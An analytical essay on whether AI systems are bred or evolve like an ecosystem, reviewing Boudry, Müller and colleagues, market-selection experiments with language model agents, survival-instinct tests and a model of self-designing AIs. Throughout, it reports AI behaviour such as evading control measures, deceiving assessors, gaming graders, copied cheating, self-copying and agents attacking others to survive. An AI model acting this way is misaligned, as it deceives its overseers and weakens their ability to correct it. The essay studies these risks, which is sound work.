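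Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, objects that precaution can do harm too, and cites the deaths from air pollution that more nuclear power would have prevented. On rare failures, he points out that dog breeders also selected for visible traits without understanding what produced them. That is true, but a fault in one dog affects only that dog and perhaps its offspring, whereas a fault in a model is present in every copy. If a model fails disastrously once in 10,000 tasks, a test of 1,000 tasks will reveal no failure about 90% of the time, but a million tasks in use will produce about a hundred such failures.

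Both sides therefore accept that blind selection would be dangerous, but they disagree about whether human control will last. Whether it lasts depends on several steps that can be examined separately.

### Does selecting for intelligence weaken control?

Boudry points out that people have selected chess programs for strength for decades, and that programs that easily beat any grandmaster are no harder to control than weak ones. But skill at chess doesn't help a program get past a password or work out how its owner tests it. Selecting for it is like breeding cattle for milk yield, which doesn't make them harder to control. Skill at programming or at predicting what people will do makes an agent useful, but could also help it get round a restriction.

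Boudry's stronger point is that an agent can be able to escape control without having a drive to do so. Selecting for intelligence would favour that drive only if agents that had it scored better, for instance because they completed more tasks by ignoring restrictions. Instrumental convergence could give agents a motive to escape without such selection, but Boudry considers that argument weak.

He also denies that today's language models deceive in the biological sense. Misleading wing markings can help a moth leave more descendants, but in his view a deployed model's future doesn't depend on whether it misleads anyone. This seems too strong. Customers who can't tell a confident wrong answer from a right one may keep paying for the model that gives it, and its developer may keep that style in the next version. Misleading answers could then spread without anyone intending it. Boudry's claim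 that these systems want nothing beyond what people programmed also fits poorly with the late version of o3, which kept or broke its promises depending on what it believed its grader rewarded.

### Are many selectors a breeder or an ecosystem?

Anyone can copy and modify an open model. In the passages Boudry quotes, Müller and colleagues argue that when so many users, hobbyists and competitors choose what to copy, the result looks "less like husbandry and more like ecology". A company may select for docility, but a platform may then select for engagement, and criminals may select for skill at attacking computers.

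Boudry replies that thousands of medieval farmers bred crops and dogs without any central plan, and the results were still domesticated. Because breeders wanted different things, they produced many different kinds of dog. He therefore expects AIs to be less likely to converge on one selfish type if the people selecting them want different things. An AI that criminals breed for attacks may do great harm, but it still serves the criminals' purposes.

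This reply leaves out that a prompt can spread faster than another even if fewer users like it. In a made-up example, two prompts for an AI assistant circulate online. Of the people who try prompt A, 90% like it, and each satisfied user passes it to two others. Only 80% like prompt B, but it makes the assistant end every answer with a link to the prompt, so each satisfied user passes it to three others. The number of new users grows 1.8-fold per round for A and 2.4-fold for B. If both start with the same number of users, B has about 18 times as many new users as A after ten rounds.

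People made all of those copies, but none of them had to want the link. It spread because it led people to copy the prompt, as a trait would spread in an ecosystem. Boudry and Friederich allow for something like this in human culture. They regard the process as relatively blind when people pass on superstitions or catchy tunes without much thought.

The number of selectors therefore matters less than whether they notice which traits they are spreading. Boudry's argument from variety works for traits that selectors disagree about, but not for those that nearly all of them reward, such as a low price.

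### Does imperfect control select for evasion?

Müller and colleagues liken attempts to control evolving AI to the use of antibiotics, which favours resistant bacteria. They argue that unless control is completely effective, it will select for the ability to evade it.

Suppose that in every generation a defence removes 90% of ordinary self-copying agents but only 50% of evasive ones, and that all survivors leave the same number of copies. The ratio of evasive to ordinary agents then grows fivefold per generation. If one agent in a million is evasive at the start, evasive agents are the majority after nine generations. If the defence removed only 20% of ordinary agents and 10% of evasive ones, they would take 118 generations to become the majority. A strict defence that many evasive agents survive can therefore select for evasion much faster than a lax one.

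But strict control also shrinks the population. If each survivor leaves five copies, the ordinary agents halve in number every generation, and a thousand of them are nearly gone after ten. The evasive agents grow 2.5-fold per generation, but only if at least one exists before the rest die out. Control therefore has to push the average number of copies per agent below one before an evasive variant appears. It doesn't have to be perfect, just as health workers eradicated smallpox without vaccinating everyone.

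The Avida organisms that evolved to copy slowly only during Ofria's test are direct evidence that selection can favour evasion. They also weaken one argument by the philosophers Boudry and Friederich, who call it circular to expect AI systems to hide selfishness from their breeders, because a system would already have to be selfish to want to hide it. Ofria's organisms evaded his test without wanting anything, because a mutation that changed what the test measured was enough.

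Boudry says that deception currently makes an AI less successful, because companies retrain models that show it. This is true only of deception the companies detect. But he and Friederich are right that a Darwinian account requires deception to build up over many generations without an effective response, and nobody has documented this in deployed AI.

Boudry expects that if some AI systems did escape, a long arms race would follow, as with computer viruses, because parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. Digital evolution only partly supports this reasoning. Parasites wiped out no host populations in Avida, but they wiped out more than half of those in Stringmol.

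### Twenty agents in a market

Most of this dispute is about what might happen, but in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) put populations of language model agents under selection and measured the result.

Each population had 20 agents, all running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differing only in their system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a task. In each of 25 rounds, every agent got the same arithmetic problem, in which it had to multiply two pairs of five-digit numbers and subtract one product from the other. An agent started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. The rest depended on the market:

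- In the accuracy market, a wrong answer cost 500 units and the length of the answer didn't matter.
- In the token market, wrong answers cost nothing, but an agent paid one unit for each token it wrote. Tokens are the words and pieces of words by which AI companies usually charge for text.

The simulation removed any agent whose balance fell below zero. To create a replacement, it picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random and had Claude rewrite that agent's prompt "with variation". The agents had no access to the payment rules, their own results or any memory of earlier rounds. The model that rewrote the prompts didn't have the rules either, so neither it nor the agents could plan for the market.

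A third, neutral condition had no money. The simulation removed two agents at random each round and replaced them with rewritten copies of randomly chosen prompts. The researchers ran each condition ten times.

| | Accuracy market | Token market | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, first and last round | 37% → 94% | 37% → 10% | 38% → 67% |
| Tokens per answer, first and last round | 312 → 443 | 309 → 160 | 310 → 383 |
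| Founding agents with descendants at the end | 5.1 of 20 | 1.3 of 20 | 6.7 of 20 |
| Share of the largest family at the end | 47% | 93% | 32% |

At first, the average agent lost 215 units per round in the accuracy market and 209 in the token market, so it would have gone bankrupt in round five of either. By the last round, the average agent made a profit of 70 units in the accuracy market. It still lost 60 in the token market, because an agent had to write fewer than 100 tokens to break even there.

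Accuracy had no effect on an agent's income in the token market, but it collapsed because it was correlated with answer length, which did affect the agent's costs. Claude gets long multiplications right mainly when it writes out the steps, and the researchers had switched off its separate thinking mode, so it could write them only in the answer. Prompts that discouraged writing out the steps saved money but ruined the arithmetic. One late prompt read "You are a silent calculator", and another read "Silence is mandatory".

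Accuracy and token use had a correlation of 0.82 across all 1,751 agents. The correlation was 0.78 in the neutral condition alone, so it came from the model rather than the markets. This makes it firmer than the correlation in the Price equation example, which arose by chance.

The neutral condition shows what rewriting does without selection. Claude tends to elaborate when it rewrites a prompt, and both accuracy and token use drifted upwards, although neither change was statistically significant over ten runs. The token market therefore probably worked against this drift, which makes its effect more convincing. In the accuracy market, rewriting may have caused some of the improvement. Subtracting the neutral result would overstate rewriting's contribution, because the neutral condition replaced two agents per round, while the accuracy market replaced fewer than one. Final accuracy was still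 significantly higher with selection than without it, but final token use was not.

Pilgrim and colleagues liken the outcome to the selfish behaviour that Hendrycks describes, because the agents took payment for useless answers. But no agent sought money or power. The researchers also set the payments and controlled the copying, and they acknowledge that their design resembles an evolutionary algorithm with an economic score. They were therefore acting as breeders, selecting agents by payments instead of a benchmark. The experiment used one model and one kind of task, and the researchers had adjusted the rewriting prompt, the population size and the number of rounds in a pilot.

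The obvious remedy, which the experiment did not test, is to charge for tokens and also fine wrong answers. In the final averages, agents from the accuracy market wrote 283 more tokens per answer than those from the token market and were right 84 percentage points more often. A rough calculation from these figures suggests that the accuracy-market agents would be more profitable if the fine were above about 337 units. A fine of 500 would be enough if customers checked every answer, but not if they checked fewer than about two-thirds.

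This is consistent with both sides of the dispute. People can breed useful agents if they reward what they care about when they buy, as airline passengers did with safety. But when checking is difficult or expensive, ordinary cost-cutting can spread a fault that no buyer wants.

Pilgrim and colleagues cite other experiments that bear more directly on selfishness. Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had agents play a donation game for ten generations, with the best half surviving each time and advising the newcomers. Cooperation increased among agents running Claude 3.5 Sonnet and decreased among those running GPT-4o. The experiment had no control condition without selection, so some of the change may have come from how the models wrote new strategies. In a bidding contest by Ying and colleagues (2026), agents learned to misrepresent their abilities and won more contracts. But each agent rewrote its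 own instructions after reflecting on its results, so the agents adapted individually and were not selected.

### Survival behaviour and copied cheating

Agents can also behave as if evolution had shaped them, even without selection. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) placed language model agents on a grid where they could gather energy, share it, reproduce, or kill other agents to take their energy. An agent died when its energy ran out. The researchers explained these rules to the agents but didn't tell them to survive.

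In one test, two agents stood side by side with little energy and no food anywhere. GPT-4o attacked in 83% of trials, and two Gemini models in 50%. Neither Claude model attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83% of trials. Masumori and Ikegami don't state the number of trials, but every percentage they report for these tests is a multiple of one-sixth, as it would be with six trials per model. If GPT-4o attacked in five of six, its true rate could be between about 36% and nearly 100%.

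In another test, agents had to fetch treasure. GPT-4o always complied when the path was safe, but only a third of the time when it crossed poison that the instructions described as deadly. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro always went ahead, but on average they got less than half as far as on the safe path, presumably because the poison killed them. Refusing to cross is therefore weak evidence of a drive to survive, since dying would also prevent an agent from delivering the treasure.

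None of this behaviour evolved during the experiment. The agents in a population and their offspring all ran the same model with the same basic instructions, so the model's tendencies did not change, however many copies a successful agent left. Masumori and Ikegami suggest that the models learned these tendencies in pretraining, from text by people who care about survival. This is plausible, but they did not test it.

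They also found that adding one sentence telling the agents they were players in a simulation game reduced GPT-4o's attack rate from 83% to 17%. They take this as a hint that the attacks reflected a real survival instinct. It fits at least as well with Boudry's view that language models continue whatever story they are given, since a stable drive shouldn't depend so much on how the instructions describe the situation. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked in half the trials with or without the added sentence, which fits Boudry's view less well.

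Cheating can also spread without selection. In experiments that Vaid reported in November 2026, AI agents learned to cheat from one another's example. Imitation doesn't require any agent to reproduce or be replaced, and it could spread a habit through a group even if the habit earned nothing. Imitation becomes selection if agents imitate successful behaviour more than unsuccessful behaviour, or if people keep and copy the agents that have picked up the habit.

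The difference affects which remedy would work. Changing what agents are paid for would reverse the trend in Pilgrim's token market, but it might do little about a habit that agents copy regardless of payment. Keeping agents from seeing each other's work could stop imitation, but it would not have changed the result of Pilgrim's experiment, where the agents never communicated.

### AIs that design their successors

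In all of these experiments, an agent's descendants closely resembled it, but an AI that designs its own successor could produce something entirely different in one step. Harris (2026) modelled this case in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*.

Possible programs form an endlessly branching tree, in which each program leads to the successors it might design. People decide how much computing power each program's descendants receive, and this amount is the program's fitness. If *y* lists how much of the population runs each program, then

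y(t + 1) = Q F y(t)

where *F* multiplies each program's share by its fitness and *Q* contains the probabilities that one program designs another. People control *F*, and the programs determine *Q*.

Fitness need not increase in this model. If every program designs only one possible successor, and each is less fit than the last, there are no fitter programs for selection to favour. A program's own fitness can also be a poor predictor of its long-term success. Suppose program A has a fitness of 3 and all its descendants have a fitness of 1, while program B has a fitness of 1 and all its descendants have a fitness of 2. After one generation, A's line is three times as large as B's, but after three generations B's line is larger, by 4 to 3. Harris calls the long-run growth rate of a line its lineage exponent.

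His main result also assumes that fitness has an upper limit and that every program has at least some fixed probability, η, of producing a locked copy of itself. A locked copy has the same fitness and designs only further copies. Under these conditions, the population's average fitness approaches the highest value that any line of programs can reach.

For example, suppose a program with a fitness of 2 makes locked copies 10% of the time and otherwise designs flawed successors. Neither these successors nor their descendants ever exceed a fitness of 1. In the next generation, locked copies are 10% of the population. Their number doubles each generation while the number of flawed programs stays the same, so locked copies make up 64% of the population four generations later and 99% after ten. Locking works like keeping an old version that can replace its failed successors.

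Harris then supposes that fitness is the sum of two parts, one from real capability and one from deceiving the people who assess the programs. If the two evolve independently, the population ends up with as much of both as it can reach, because the sum is at its maximum only when each part is. He suggests judging programs by objective measures, such as performance on a well-defined computing task, instead of by human opinion. Programs might still game the measure, but selection would no longer favour deceiving people.

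The result about deception depends heavily on the model's assumptions that deception always helps, doesn't reduce capability and never leads people to cut off a program they have caught. If detection were likely enough, deception would lower fitness and selection would work against it. Avida also shows a limit to Harris's remedy. Ofria's test was fully automatic and involved no human judgement, but the organisms still evolved behaviour that made its results misleading.

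The model also leaves out communication between AI systems and how they respond to people's actions. Its theorems describe the very long run, so they don't show whether a population would approach its maximum in ten generations or ten million. Although the programs design their own descendants, the model describes a breeder setting because people decide which programs get computing power.

### From copies to lineages

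An ecosystem would require AI systems that control their own copying. Language models have already copied themselves in tests, sometimes without being explicitly told to, though Müller and colleagues accept that this behavior is not yet a result of evolution.

For evolution to begin, copies would have to differ in ways that they pass on. An exact copy of a model's weights inherits everything, but selection has no effect if all the copies are identical. Copying errors are unlikely to create differences, because computers copy data very accurately. Boudry and Friederich note that most computer viruses spread without mutating. Differences are more likely to come from agents that rewrite their prompts, keep memories or retrain their weights, and then pass the changes on to their copies.

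Those differences would also have to affect how many copies an agent leaves, for example because some variants are better at obtaining computing power or avoiding removal. If a single model escaped and people deleted it the next day, that would be a security failure, but it would not start a lineage.

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose checking agent systems for these ingredients by asking whether a system can create new instances of itself, whether changes persist and pass to those instances, what produces variation, what selects among the variants, and what access the system has to the outside world. Their list is useful but broad. Because it counts benchmarks and market success as selection pressures, a system under full human control could meet much of it. To distinguish a breeder from an ecosystem, an inspector would also have to ask whether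 a variant can keep spreading after the people in charge have decided against it.

They also want developers to record the ancestry of prompts, memories and modified models. Pilgrim and colleagues had such records for every prompt, so they could tell that in eight of the ten token markets, all the final agents descended from a single founder.
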